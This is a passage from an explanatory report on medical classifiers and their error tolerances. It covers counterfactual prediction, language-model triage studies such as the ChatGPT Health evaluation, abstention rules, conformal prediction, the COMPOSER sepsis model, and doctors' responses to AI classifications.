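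Diagnosis avoids part of the problem, because predicting that a patient has pneumonia does not give them pneumonia. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) rely on this in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, which uses a trial of an older model to estimate a range for a new version's effect on patients. They assume that the prediction does not influence the true label, and that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one. The radiotherapy example breaks both assumptions, because the hospital's response to the predictions caused 20 of the deaths.

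Zhang and colleagues offer a partial check on the first assumption. The check uses trial patients for whom one model was right and another was wrong. If these patients did better with the model that was wrong, the assumption is false, but passing the check does not prove it true. They say their method suits diagnostic tasks in which someone can establish the correct answer afterwards. But even some diagnostic labels depend on the prediction. For example, sepsis alerts can help create a Sepsis-3 label.

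### Evidence from clinics

Doctors sometimes withhold treatment because of a prediction. Van Amsterdam and colleagues mention prognostic scores for small cell lung cancer, which doctors use to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook because they expect the treatment to be futile. The conditions for a self-fulfilling prophecy therefore exist in practice, but this isn't evidence that these scores have caused deaths.

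*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that refuses ECMO (a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body) to anyone whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. This rules out people with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. If ECMO later improves enough to save some of them, the hospital won't find out, because it no longer offers them the treatment.

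*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of predictions that influence what they predict, cites research in which self-fulfilling prophecies in resuscitation decisions affected survival. This is closer to direct evidence of harm, but a doctor's pessimism can have the same effect without software, so we cannot tell from this finding alone how much a model would add. *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a checklist for AI tools in palliative care, says that general guidance on medical AI largely omits the hazard of self-fulfilling prophecies.

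One partial safeguard is to give less weight in training to outcomes that earlier treatment decisions influenced. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests this for disputes over whether further treatment is pointless, but acknowledges that it leaves less data to learn from. The remaining patients may also be unusual. Those whose doctors kept treating them despite a poor prognosis may have been stronger than their records suggest, and a model trained on them would then be too optimistic about other patients with similar records.

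### Predicting the outcome of a stated treatment

A developer can instead train a model to predict a patient's risk under a specific treatment, such as the risk of death if the patient is treated at home. *Semiparametric Inference for Counterfactual Regression under Intervention-Driven Shift* (2025) calls this counterfactual prediction. In the pneumonia example, the predicted risk would be 25% with asthma and 9% without, and a hospital that admitted the higher-risk patients would choose correctly. The treatment can also be a policy for a whole population, such as limiting access to 10% of people.

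Heart disease shows how the calculation can work. Many people in a study of heart attacks start taking statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, before the study ends. Their recorded outcomes then understate their risk without the drug. Researchers can use an estimate of the drug's effect to work out when each person would have had a heart attack if they had not taken it. Suppose a group on statins has a ten-year risk of 7.6%, and statins cut the rate of heart attacks by 25% (invented figures). The risk without statins is then

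1 − (1 − 0.076)^(1/0.75) = 10%

If statins really cut the rate by 40%, the answer is 12.3%. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) uses reconstructed survival times of this kind to test its models, so a wrong estimate of the drug's effect could distort the test as well as the model. The paper also reconstructs survival times differently for a patient's risk if "untreated" and the risk if doctors "do nothing", so developers have to state which one they mean.

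The main difficulty is estimating what would happen under care that patients did not receive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that researchers need either large, high-quality randomised trials with detailed patient information, or ordinary records in which no unrecorded factor affected both the treatment and the outcome. The pneumonia records might not meet the second condition. If doctors sent home only the 5% of asthma patients who looked healthiest, perhaps 10% of those patients would die, and a model would estimate the risk of dying under home care as 10% instead of 25%.

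Records cannot be used to compare treatments if nobody received the alternative. In the radiotherapy example, the hospital had treated everyone, so the developers could not learn from its data what would happen to untreated patients, whatever method they used. They would need a trial or records from elsewhere.

### Estimating how much treatment helps

An accurate prediction of what will happen to patients without treatment may not identify who should be treated. Suppose a hospital has one free bed, and a patient with advanced cancer also has pneumonia.

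| | Risk of death at home | Risk of death in hospital | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 25% | 5% | 20 points |
| No asthma | 9% | 4% | 5 points |
| Advanced cancer | 60% | 58% | 2 points |

Patients with cancer have the highest risk, but a bed would save the most lives if it went to patients with asthma. The last column shows the treatment effect for each type of patient, called the conditional average treatment effect.

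Ranking patients by risk shows who would benefit most if treatment removes the same fraction of everyone's risk. A drug that prevents a quarter of heart attacks lowers a 20% risk by 5 points and a 4% risk by 1 point. According to van Amsterdam and colleagues, doctors expect roughly this pattern with cholesterol drugs. That assumption is unsafe for treatments that can be futile, as hospital care nearly is for the patient with cancer. *Responsible and innovative AI for mental health care* accepts that risk predictions can help doctors decide whom to see first, but says that doctors choosing a treatment need to know which one improves outcomes for which patients.

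Estimating a treatment's effect requires the same assumptions about the data as predicting outcomes under a stated treatment, and usually more patients. Suppose a trial treated 100 pneumonia patients without asthma in hospital and 100 at home. If 4% of the hospital patients and 9% of the home patients died, the estimated benefit of admission would be 5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way. This result would not show whether admission helped, and dividing the patients into smaller groups would increase the uncertainty.

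Researchers who have only ordinary records can design their analysis as if they were running a trial, an approach called target trial emulation. *Artificial intelligence in acute and critical care* recommends this approach and says the plan should specify both the model and the action its output triggers. Careful design prevents some mistakes, such as starting follow-up at different times for treated and untreated patients, but it cannot recover patient information that nobody recorded.

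### Models that doctors can read

The researchers in the pneumonia project discovered the asthma pattern because one of their models was readable. Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to data on 14,199 of the patients, 10.9% of whom had died, with a model that is both readable and accurate. It adds up a separate contribution from each feature, plus contributions from a few pairs of features:

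log odds of death = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age and cancer) + …

Each f is a graph that a doctor can inspect. This readability did not reduce accuracy, at least on these data. The model had an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which are hard to interpret.

The new model again linked asthma to a lower risk of death. It also linked chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain to a lower risk, which researchers on the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also get earlier and more aggressive care, but they want someone to investigate before changing the model.

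An expert can correct a graph by setting its contribution to zero or by redrawing it. In the invented example, setting asthma to zero would give those patients a risk of about 8%, like everyone else. They would be admitted, but 8% is still far below their 25% risk at home. To redraw the graph, the expert needs to know that risk, which the records may not show. Removing asthma from the data and retraining could also fail, because the model might relearn part of the pattern from wheezing, another of its 46 features.

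This method depends on a doctor noticing that something looks wrong. The asthma rule stood out because it contradicted medical knowledge, but a harmful pattern can also be consistent with medical knowledge. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at about age 86. Caruana and colleagues say that the jump may be an artefact, or that doctors may treat patients over 85 differently and so increase their risk of death. A doctor reading the graph would hardly be surprised that very old patients die more often. A doctor would be even less likely to question the radiotherapy model, because patients with fast-growing tumours do die sooner, and the model would not show that these are the patients radiotherapy helps.

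## Do language models weigh missed cases against false alarms?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and similar products, is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. If someone describes a patient and asks for one word, "high" or "low", the model acts as a classifier, and the question supplies its class set. The model has an error tolerance even if nobody chooses a threshold.

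A language model gives every possible next word a probability. If it gives "low" 55% and "high" 45%, and the software picks the more probable word, the answer is "low". The 45% is the probability of the word "high", not the patient's risk of disease. The answer tends to switch to "high" at some level of risk, which depends on the text the model learned from, its later training in how to answer questions, and the wording of the request. A hospital can find that level only by testing the model on patients with known outcomes.

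Liu and colleagues ran such a test on four open-weight models, which anyone can download and inspect. They turned 768 records from a public dataset on diabetes among Pima women into short descriptions and asked each model whether the woman's risk of developing diabetes was high or low. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Flagged among women with diabetes | Flagged among women without it |
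|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 98% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88% | 51% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 95% | 62% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 93% | 53% |

All four models lean towards "high", which might suit a clinic whose only follow-up is a cheap blood test. A clinic that switched from Llama-3.1-8B to Qwen-2.5-7B would find 10 more of every 100 women with diabetes but falsely flag 21 more of every 100 without it, and it could easily fail to notice the change.

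### Stating the costs in the prompt

Liu and colleagues then added a sentence to specify how bad a missed case was compared with a false alarm. They used 11 ratios, from a missed case being 20 times as bad to a false alarm being 20 times as bad, and worded the sentence in three ways.

If a miss goes from being twice as bad as a false alarm to 20 times as bad, the treatment threshold falls from 33% to about 5%, so answers should shift towards "high". When the false alarm is the worse error, the same change raises the threshold from 67% to 95%, so answers should shift towards "low".

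A model passed the first test, the mirror test, if its answers for most patients moved the right way in both cases. The researchers measured the odds of "high" against "low" to detect movements too small to change the answer. The second test, for coherence, checked whether the odds moved in the right order across all five ratios on each side.

The table shows some results of the mirror test, converted here from average log odds. A correct response has a number above 1 in the first column and below 1 in the second.

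| Model and wording | Odds of "high" when a miss costs more | Odds of "high" when a false alarm costs more |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B, original | × 2.0 | × 0.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, original | × 1.6 | × 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B, second paraphrase | × 0.2 | × 1.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, original | × 1.3 | × 1.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, second paraphrase | × 0.7 | × 0.6 |

Of the 12 combinations of model and wording, only the two larger models with the original wording passed both tests. Qwen-2.5-7B's answers shifted by the same amount whichever error was weighted more heavily, so it seems to have reacted to the larger number and not to what the number described.

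The second paraphrase was "A missed diagnosis is [X]-fold more serious than an unnecessary alert." With that wording, raising X from 2 to 20 made Qwen-2.5-32B less likely to answer "high" for all but 2 of the 768 women. A hospital that used this sentence to make the model more cautious would have made it miss more cases.

The count of two depends partly on which ratios the mirror test compares. When the test uses a ratio of 10 instead of 20, Llama-3.1-70B's average response moves in the right direction under all three wordings, so this model, the largest, was less erratic than the headline result suggests. Qwen-2.5-32B still fails under both paraphrases.

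Even a statement that the two errors were equally bad moved every model towards "low". For Llama-3.1-70B, it typically cut the odds of "high" by about two thirds. This may have been sensible, since the model had been flagging more than half of the women without diabetes.

### Information the models held but seldom used

A model could fail these tests because it doesn't represent how bad each error is, or because it does but doesn't use that information in its decisions. To distinguish these explanations, Liu and colleagues averaged the models' internal activity over prompts that made misses the worse error, and separately over prompts that made false alarms the worse error. They then checked which average the models' activity resembled for each new patient.

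This simple comparison could identify which error was worse in every model. It was always right in the first 30 layers of Llama-3.1-70B, although early layers partly reflect the words in the prompt. The same method predicted which women had diabetes with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.83, about as well as conventional classifiers. The models therefore contained both pieces of information needed for the decision.

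However, the models did not represent the seriousness of the two errors as decision theory would suggest. If a model treated the errors as opposites, making a missed case more serious should shift its internal activity in the opposite direction from making a false alarm more serious. This did not happen in any of the models. The finding is only suggestive, because the researchers observed the activity but did not alter it to see whether the answers changed.

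The study has other limits. The dataset dates from the 1980s and has eight measurements per woman. All four models came out in 2024 and are far behind the best models of late 2026. They had to answer in one word, without first working through the problem as newer "reasoning" models do. Neither test measured whether the answers moved far enough, so they may have moved too little even in the two combinations that passed.

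### ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York began testing how well it judged urgency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) describes the test, which used 30 invented cases, each written with and without test results and examination findings. The researchers also varied the patient's race and gender, and whether the description included an obstacle to getting care or a remark that might sway the answer, for a total of 960 prompts.

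The chatbot had to choose one of four classes for each case, and three doctors decided the correct one. For half of the cases, the doctors accepted either of two neighbouring classes. The table covers the other half, which had a single correct class. Under-triage means choosing too low a class, and over-triage means choosing one that is too high.

| Correct class | Responses | Correct | Under-triage | Over-triage |
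|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor within weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| Go to the emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health had a low threshold for advising people to see a doctor but a high threshold for advising them to go to the emergency department. No single weighting of missed cases against false alarms describes this pattern, because four ordered classes have three boundaries, each with its own error tolerance. In the peer review file, a reviewer suggested that extreme cases are rare in the training data, which would pull answers towards the middle classes. Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted this as a possible explanation.

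The 51.6% needs careful interpretation because it comes from only two medical conditions. The chatbot under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. Reviewers prompted the researchers to add four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, and the chatbot sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 responses. Across all six conditions, it missed the emergency in 33 of 192 responses, or 17%. One reviewer pointed out that changing a patient's race or gender hardly affected the answers, so the 960 prompts amount to far fewer independent tests.

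In some of the ketoacidosis errors, the chatbot seems to have recognised the disease but set the threshold for emergency care too high. In one, it wrote that the results were "most consistent with early or mild diabetic ketoacidosis" but advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

Wording mattered most in borderline cases, where the advice shifted in 13.3% of responses with the swaying remark and 3.3% without it. In clear cases that needed care promptly, the remark had no significant effect on under-triage.

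According to NDTV (2026), OpenAI welcomed independent research but said that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product, and that it continually updates the product. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that real users would probably get worse results because their descriptions are less complete. UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* provides some support for this, describing another study in which a model triaged accurately on its own but much less accurately when real people supplied the information.

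CBS News' *ChatGPT now has a space for sharing medical records. Should you?* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since announced a new health section in ChatGPT. Outsiders can no longer use the version the researchers tested, and later researchers have instead given the same cases to other models.

### Was the problem knowledge, format or threshold?

In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tried five leading models and concluded that the test's format caused the failures. The test made the chatbot pick a letter, told it to use only the information in the message, and kept it from asking questions, none of which is normal when a consumer uses a chatbot. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (2026) offers some support from an analysis of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Three of the model's internal features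 linked to medical content responded almost identically in the two prompt formats compared, with median differences below 1%.

Even if the format is responsible for the results, they still matter to anyone building a product, because software that routes patients usually needs an answer from a fixed list. If changing the format changes how many emergencies the model misses, it also changes the model's error tolerance.

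In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) blame the threshold more than the model's medical knowledge. They gave the cases to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, including GPT-5-mini, which reportedly powered ChatGPT Health. They asked for the probability that the patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a yes or no on going to the emergency department.

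The models' probabilities ranked patients well. With the models set to reason at length, the AUROC was between 0.95 and 0.99 on 576 prompts, 64 of them emergencies. But those 64 prompts all describe the same asthma and ketoacidosis cases, so the result shows only that the models could tell two emergencies from 16 less urgent scenarios.

ChatGPT Health sent 48% of the emergencies and about 10% of the other patients to the emergency department. The other models, without instructions about how harmful each kind of error is, sent 94% to 100% of the emergencies and 12% to 28% of the others. Even a model with the worst of both figures (94% and 28%) would do less harm than ChatGPT Health if a missed emergency is more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

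Telling GPT-5-mini that a missed emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit raised the share of emergencies it caught by roughly 50%, with no increase in unnecessary referrals. Lowering the threshold for flagging an emergency usually adds false alarms, so this result suggests that the threshold was only part of the problem. Yamin and colleagues also find that ChatGPT Health caught fewer emergencies than GPT-5-mini's probabilities would have allowed at the same false-alarm rate. They suggest that the product may not have used a consistent ratio to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms.

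The definition of an emergency also affects these results. In 12 of the original scenarios, doctors were unsure whether the patient needed the emergency department or an appointment within 24 to 48 hours. Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted either answer, and ChatGPT Health was right 99.5% of the time. In a second analysis, Yamin and colleagues classed such cases as emergencies, so advice to wait for an appointment counted as a miss.

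### Do newer models follow stated costs?

Yamin and colleagues compared each model's yes-or-no answers with its own probabilities to infer how heavily it weighed missed cases against false alarms. For example, a model that refers patients once its estimated probability of an emergency passes 1 in 11 is treating a missed emergency as ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit. The researchers then gave the models seven such weightings, from 1:100 to 100:1, and checked whether the answers followed them.

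| Model | Response to the stated ratio |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Followed it closely, even with minimal reasoning |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4, with reasoning | Followed it closely over most of the range |
| GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V4, without reasoning | Barely changed |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 | Moved in the right direction, but too little at the extremes |

These results are much better than those of Liu and colleagues, although small models answering without reasoning did badly in both studies. But the prompts also differed. Yamin and colleagues listed the cost of each error, told the model that it had training in decision analysis, and asked it to minimise the expected cost, while Liu and colleagues only stated the ratio. Yamin and colleagues got similar results with a second prompt that gave a probability threshold instead of costs, but they did not try everyday paraphrases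 like the one that reversed Qwen-2.5-32B's response. Newer models are clearly better at following an explicit cost ratio, but it is less certain that they would follow a casually worded one.

When the prompt did not specify how bad each error was, every model behaved as if a missed emergency was worse than an unnecessary visit, but how much worse depended on the model and on how long it reasoned. Giving more weight to missed emergencies does not guarantee safe advice, because the model applies that weight to its own probability estimates, and most of the models were poorly calibrated. For example, a model that sends patients to hospital only when it estimates the probability of an emergency at above 25% is treating a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm. If it gives a group of real emergencies a probability of 20%, it sends none of those patients to hospital.

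Other tests from 2026 also show large differences between models. In *AcuityBench* (2026), no model was best at avoiding both under-triage and over-triage. Gemini 2.5 Pro under-triaged the fewest cases but over-triaged relatively many, while GPT-5-mini did the reverse.

*Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) reports more favourable results. Its four leading language-model set-ups made no severe under-triage errors (at least two levels too low), while conventionally trained classifiers made them in 27% to 31% of cases. The test had only 26 emergencies, so finding no such errors is still compatible with a true rate of about 10%. GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, had the lowest overall under-triage rate, at 5.3%. It was less accurate than the leaders by the study's main measure, so choosing the most accurate model would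 have meant more under-triage.

Instructions can greatly change how often a model misses urgent cases. In *CARE-Bench* (2026), prompting reduced under-triage by Mistral Large 3 from 32.6% to 9.6%, while over-triage rose only from 25.9% to 27.4%. Some of the original under-triage may have occurred because the test cut answers off after about 300 tokens (words or parts of words). A check found that 66 of the model's 538 answers were incomplete and might have been correct if finished.

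A model's stated confidence does not reliably warn of a dangerous error. *ELICITED* (2026) examined patients whom hospitals had put in the two most urgent of five levels but models had put in the two least urgent. GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5 reported lower confidence when they made this mistake, but the study found that a model can make a large error without reporting lower confidence.

Developers also have to choose how heavily to penalize each kind of error when they compare models. *IyawoBench v2.0* (2026), a test based on primary care in Nigeria, scores the same answers under three sets of penalties. One gives a missed emergency a penalty of 50 and penalizes unnecessary referrals lightly. Another, for regions whose hospitals are nearly full, gives an unnecessary emergency referral a penalty of 8. The test can help a clinic pick a model whose pattern of errors suits its priorities, but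 because every model gets the same prompt, it does not show whether a model would adapt to those priorities.

A hospital can weigh missed cases against false alarms itself instead of relying on the model to do it. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the hospital ask the model only for a probability, then set the threshold using cases its own doctors have reviewed, as it could with any other score that ranks patients well. It would need to recheck the threshold over time. Someone typing symptoms into a chatbot at home has no reviewed cases to use and depends on the product's error tolerance.

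## Does passing uncertain cases to a clinician prevent harm?

Developers can let a classifier abstain, which means that it passes a patient's case to a clinician instead of classifying it. This prevents harm only if the classifier abstains on the patients it would have misclassified and the clinician does better with them.

### When is a review worth its cost?

In 1970 the computer scientist C. K. Chow published a rule for when a classifier should abstain. Suppose a correct class costs nothing, a wrong class costs C_error and a clinician's review costs C_review. If the most probable class has probability p, outputting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_error. The classifier should abstain when that is more than the cost of a review, which happens when

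p < 1 − C_review / C_error

If an error is ten times as bad as a review, the classifier should abstain whenever its highest probability is below 90%. The telemedicine system in Rajasthan alerts the doctor only when that probability is below 45%, which in effect treats a review as 55% as bad as an error.

When one kind of error is worse than the other, the same reasoning gives a range of risks for which review is the best option. Suppose a missed case counts as a loss of 19, a needless treatment as 1 and a review as 0.5. For a patient with risk p, the expected loss is 19p from doing nothing and 1 − p from treating. Review has the lowest expected loss when the risk is between 2.6% and 50%.

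This assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the clinician misses one in ten patients who have the disease, the expected loss from a review is 0.5 + 1.9p, and the range of probabilities where review is the best option shrinks to between 2.9% and 17%. Above 17%, treating everyone is better than asking the clinician.

Clinicians also err more often with some patients than with others, and some developers train models to account for this. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) describes this approach as algorithmic triage, in which a classifier handles some cases and leaves the rest to human experts. Suppose a classifier has an 80% chance of being right about each of two X-rays. A radiologist has a 95% chance with the first but only 60% with the second, where other bones hide the fracture.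 Chow's rule with the same penalty for every review treats the two X-rays alike, while a model trained to defer would send only the first to the radiologist.

To train such a model, developers need records of what clinicians decided about the same patients, which they check against the labels. If the label is the clinician's own decision, as it was in Rajasthan, the clinician will appear to make no mistakes. Estimates of clinicians' accuracy can also go out of date, for example when radiologists who used to read every X-ray start reading only the difficult ones.

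### Lists of possible classes

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible classes, called a prediction set, instead of a single class. The developers start with labelled patients they did not use in training. For each patient, they calculate 1 minus the probability the model gave to the recorded class, so a high result means that the model fitted that patient badly. With 19 patients and a target of including the correct class 90% of the time, they take the 18th smallest result as the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.85, the set for a new patient contains every class with a probability of at least 0.15.

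| | Melanoma | Mole | Benign keratosis | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First new patient | 5% | 94% | 1% | Mole |
| Second new patient | 30% | 60% | 10% | Melanoma, mole |

The hospital could pass on anyone whose set contains more than one class, such as the second patient.

The method comes with a guarantee. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other 19, the new patient's result is equally likely to take any of the 20 places when all the results are put in order. The set contains the recorded class if the result is among the lowest 18, which has a probability of 18/20, or 90%. In general, with n patients and an accepted miss rate of α, developers use the k-th smallest result, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. Then

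probability that the set contains the recorded class ≥ 1 − α

This holds even if the model is poor or badly calibrated, although a poor model will produce long lists.

The guarantee is an average over all patients. If 5% of patients have melanoma, the sets could omit melanoma for all of them and still contain the right class 95% of the time. A variant called Mondrian conformal prediction can prevent this by using a separate cut-off for each class. *Development and Validation of an Interpretable Conformal Predictor to Predict Sepsis Mortality* applies this variant to the risk of death from sepsis. However, if a class has fewer than nine labelled patients, a 90% guarantee for that class requires including it in every set. The four sparsest categories in the Rajasthan data each had five records or fewer, so every patient's set would include all four.

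### When the list omits the right answer

A prediction set can cause a doctor to miss a diagnosis she would otherwise have made. For example, if a dermatologist would have recognised a melanoma but has to choose from a set containing only "mole" and "benign keratosis", she will get the diagnosis wrong.

Straitouri and colleagues study systems that require experts to choose from a prediction set. Under this restriction, experts don't need to judge when to trust the set, and earlier work found that such systems can improve their average accuracy. Straitouri and colleagues also cite a study of a Google tool that uses prediction sets for skin conditions, in which doctors and nurses improved their diagnoses in one of every eight to ten cases.

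Counterfactual harm occurs when an expert would classify a case correctly alone but incorrectly with the system. One way to estimate it is to assume that an expert who can pick the right class from a long list would also pick it from a shorter list that still contains it. Under this assumption, the system causes harm only when the expert is right alone and the system's shorter list omits the right class. A hospital can therefore estimate the harm in advance by asking its doctors to classify cases unaided and checking which of their correct answers the system's lists would have left out.

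No experiment can confirm that assumption, because nobody can observe the same doctor making the same decision both with and without the list. A weaker assumption, which experiments can test, is that shortening a list in this way never lowers experts' average success rate. It gives a range instead of a single figure:

P(right alone, class omitted) ≤ average harm ≤ P(right alone, class omitted) + P(wrong alone, class included)

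Suppose dermatologists classify 1,000 growths unaided and get 800 right. The sets omit the right class for 40 of those 800 and include it for 150 of the 200 that the dermatologists got wrong. Under the stronger assumption, the system would harm 4% of cases. Under the weaker one, it could harm from 4% to 19%.

The method then finds cut-offs that keep the average harm below a limit the user chooses. A 2% limit would require longer lists, which would rule out fewer right answers but give less help with the 150 errors. Straitouri and colleagues found this trade-off between accuracy and harm when they tested the method on human predictions from two earlier studies. Because the limit applies to the average and every lost right answer counts equally, most of the harm could still fall on patients with melanoma.

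### Recognising unfamiliar patients

Neither Chow's rule nor the prediction set above would have helped the patient with Merkel cell carcinoma, because the classifier gave "mole" a probability of 93.6%. Another approach is to check whether a patient resembles those in the training data before trusting the probabilities.

Roy, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, tried this with rare skin conditions. They trained the classifier on some rare conditions, with a separate abstention class for each, and tested it on others that were not in the training data. Their method detected these better than earlier methods that had also trained on unusual cases. But such methods work less well when an unlisted disease looks like a listed one, as leukaemic retinopathy looks like diabetic retinopathy.

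*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego that uses a check of this kind. Every hour, a neural network condenses the patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other data into a short list of numbers. COMPOSER compares this list with two stored collections from past patients, one with sepsis and one without. For each collection, it calculates the share of stored examples that are at least as unusual as the new patient. If the share is above 5% for either collection, COMPOSER gives the patient a risk score; otherwise it outputs "indeterminate".

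"Indeterminate" therefore means that the patient is unfamiliar, not that the case is borderline. A patient who resembles both collections gets a score, even if sepsis is about as likely as not. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes a later version that sends borderline scores to a language model, which considers 19 conditions, including severe sepsis and others that resemble it.

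Shashikumar and colleagues tested COMPOSER on data from San Diego and from Emory University Hospital, whose data was not used to train it. This table compares COMPOSER's results at Emory with those of a simpler neural network that used the same inputs.

| | Intensive care | Emergency department |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per patient-hour, simpler network | 0.296 | 0.172 |
| False alarms per patient-hour, COMPOSER | 0.043 | 0.038 |
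| Reduction | 85.5% | 77.9% |
| PPV, simpler network | 23.0% | 13.0% |
| PPV, COMPOSER | 24.3% | 13.4% |

In a 20-bed intensive care unit, false alarms would fall from about six an hour to fewer than one. The PPVs are hard to reconcile with a reduction this large. If the two models caught similar numbers of cases, removing 85% of the false alarms should have raised the PPV from 23% to about 67%. The paper may count alarms differently for the two measures, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

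Abstention probably doesn't explain the whole reduction in false alarms. In intensive care, COMPOSER rejected about a quarter of the hourly readings from patients without sepsis, while the simpler network falsely flagged a third of them. Even if every rejected reading would have been a false alarm, abstention would only just account for the reduction. COMPOSER also gives less weight to old measurements, which may have helped.

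Rejecting readings seems to have hidden few cases of sepsis. COMPOSER rejected 12% to 14% of the relevant readings from intensive-care patients with sepsis. But it makes a new prediction every hour, and in a typical group of patients it rejected every relevant reading for only about 1% of those with sepsis. About half of its false alarms were for patients who had another serious problem within three days, such as a suspected infection without organ failure or the need for a ventilator.

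Shashikumar and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't obvious how staff should treat a patient with an indeterminate result differently from a low-risk one. When the university's hospitals began to use COMPOSER, an alert appeared only if the score passed a threshold, so an indeterminate result apparently produced no alert. If so, abstaining spares the nurse a doubtful alarm but doesn't prompt anyone to examine the patient.

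### Deaths from sepsis after COMPOSER's introduction

In *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024) compared patients with sepsis in two San Diego emergency departments before and after COMPOSER was introduced. The study included 5,065 patients from the 23 months before and 1,152 from the five months after. They also used the earlier data to forecast what would have happened without COMPOSER.

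| | Before | Forecast without COMPOSER | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
| Received the full package of recommended sepsis care | 48.3% | 48.4% | 53.4% |

The reported 17% reduction in deaths compares the actual death rate with a forecast. The actual rate was 1.9 percentage points lower than forecast (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.5), or about 22 fewer deaths. Compared with the rate observed before, mortality fell by only 0.8 points, or about 8%, which could easily be due to chance.

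More than half of the estimated benefit depends on the forecast that mortality would have risen. That forecast is plausible, because the later period ran from December to April and sepsis tends to be deadlier in winter. Boussina and colleagues also adjusted for age, other illnesses, Covid-19 and how busy the departments were. But their earlier data covered only one complete winter and part of another, both during the pandemic, so they provide little evidence of what mortality would have been in a normal winter.

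The reduction was statistically significant at the hospital that serves many disadvantaged patients, but not at the other, which specialises in complex cases. The departments trained nurses to use the alerts but had no other programme to improve quality at the time. The study did not measure whether the alerts led to unnecessary antibiotics for people without sepsis.

Nurses appear to have been an important part of the system. Each received an average of 1.65 alerts a month and decided whether to involve a doctor. For about 55% of alerts, they said they would do so immediately, and those patients got antibiotics sooner than patients whose alerts nobody acknowledged. The nurses' decisions may have caused this, or the nurses may have called doctors for the patients who were most obviously ill. The study did not test COMPOSER without the "indeterminate" output, so it cannot show whether abstention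 saved any of the lives.

### Confident errors from a bad label

All these methods can fail when the label is wrong, as it was for the nursing-home patient whose antibiotics had suppressed the bacteria in her blood sample. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 past patients like her (all figures invented), of whom 400 had an infection but only 20 had samples that grew bacteria. A model that has learned the labels perfectly gives each new patient like her a 98% probability of "no infection".

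Chow's rule with a cut-off of 90% would not pass any of these patients to a clinician. Their prediction sets would contain only "no infection", and a test of the guarantee would count 98% of those sets as correct. A check for unfamiliar patients would find many similar examples. A model trained to defer would do even worse. Its training data would seem to show that doctors were wrong to suspect an infection in the other 380, so it would learn to defer to doctors less.

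The methods pass patients to a clinician when there is doubt about what the label will be, and here there is little doubt. The same is true of patients whose predicted need is too low because little has been spent on their care. Only a clinician who disagrees with a confident output can catch these errors.

### Do clinicians notice when a class is wrong?

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether doctors can learn from experience that a classification is wrong. They told 105 doctors that an AI had classified 60 fictitious patients as either highly sensitive or less sensitive to a new drug. The doctors decided whether to treat each patient and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. The classes did not predict who would benefit from the drug, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with it and 20% without it. In a second experiment, with 118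 other doctors, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it.

| | "Highly sensitive" | "Less sensitive" | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% | – |
| Working drug: judged effectiveness (0–100) | 69.5 | 51 | 50 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% | – |
| Useless drug: judged effectiveness (0–100) | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

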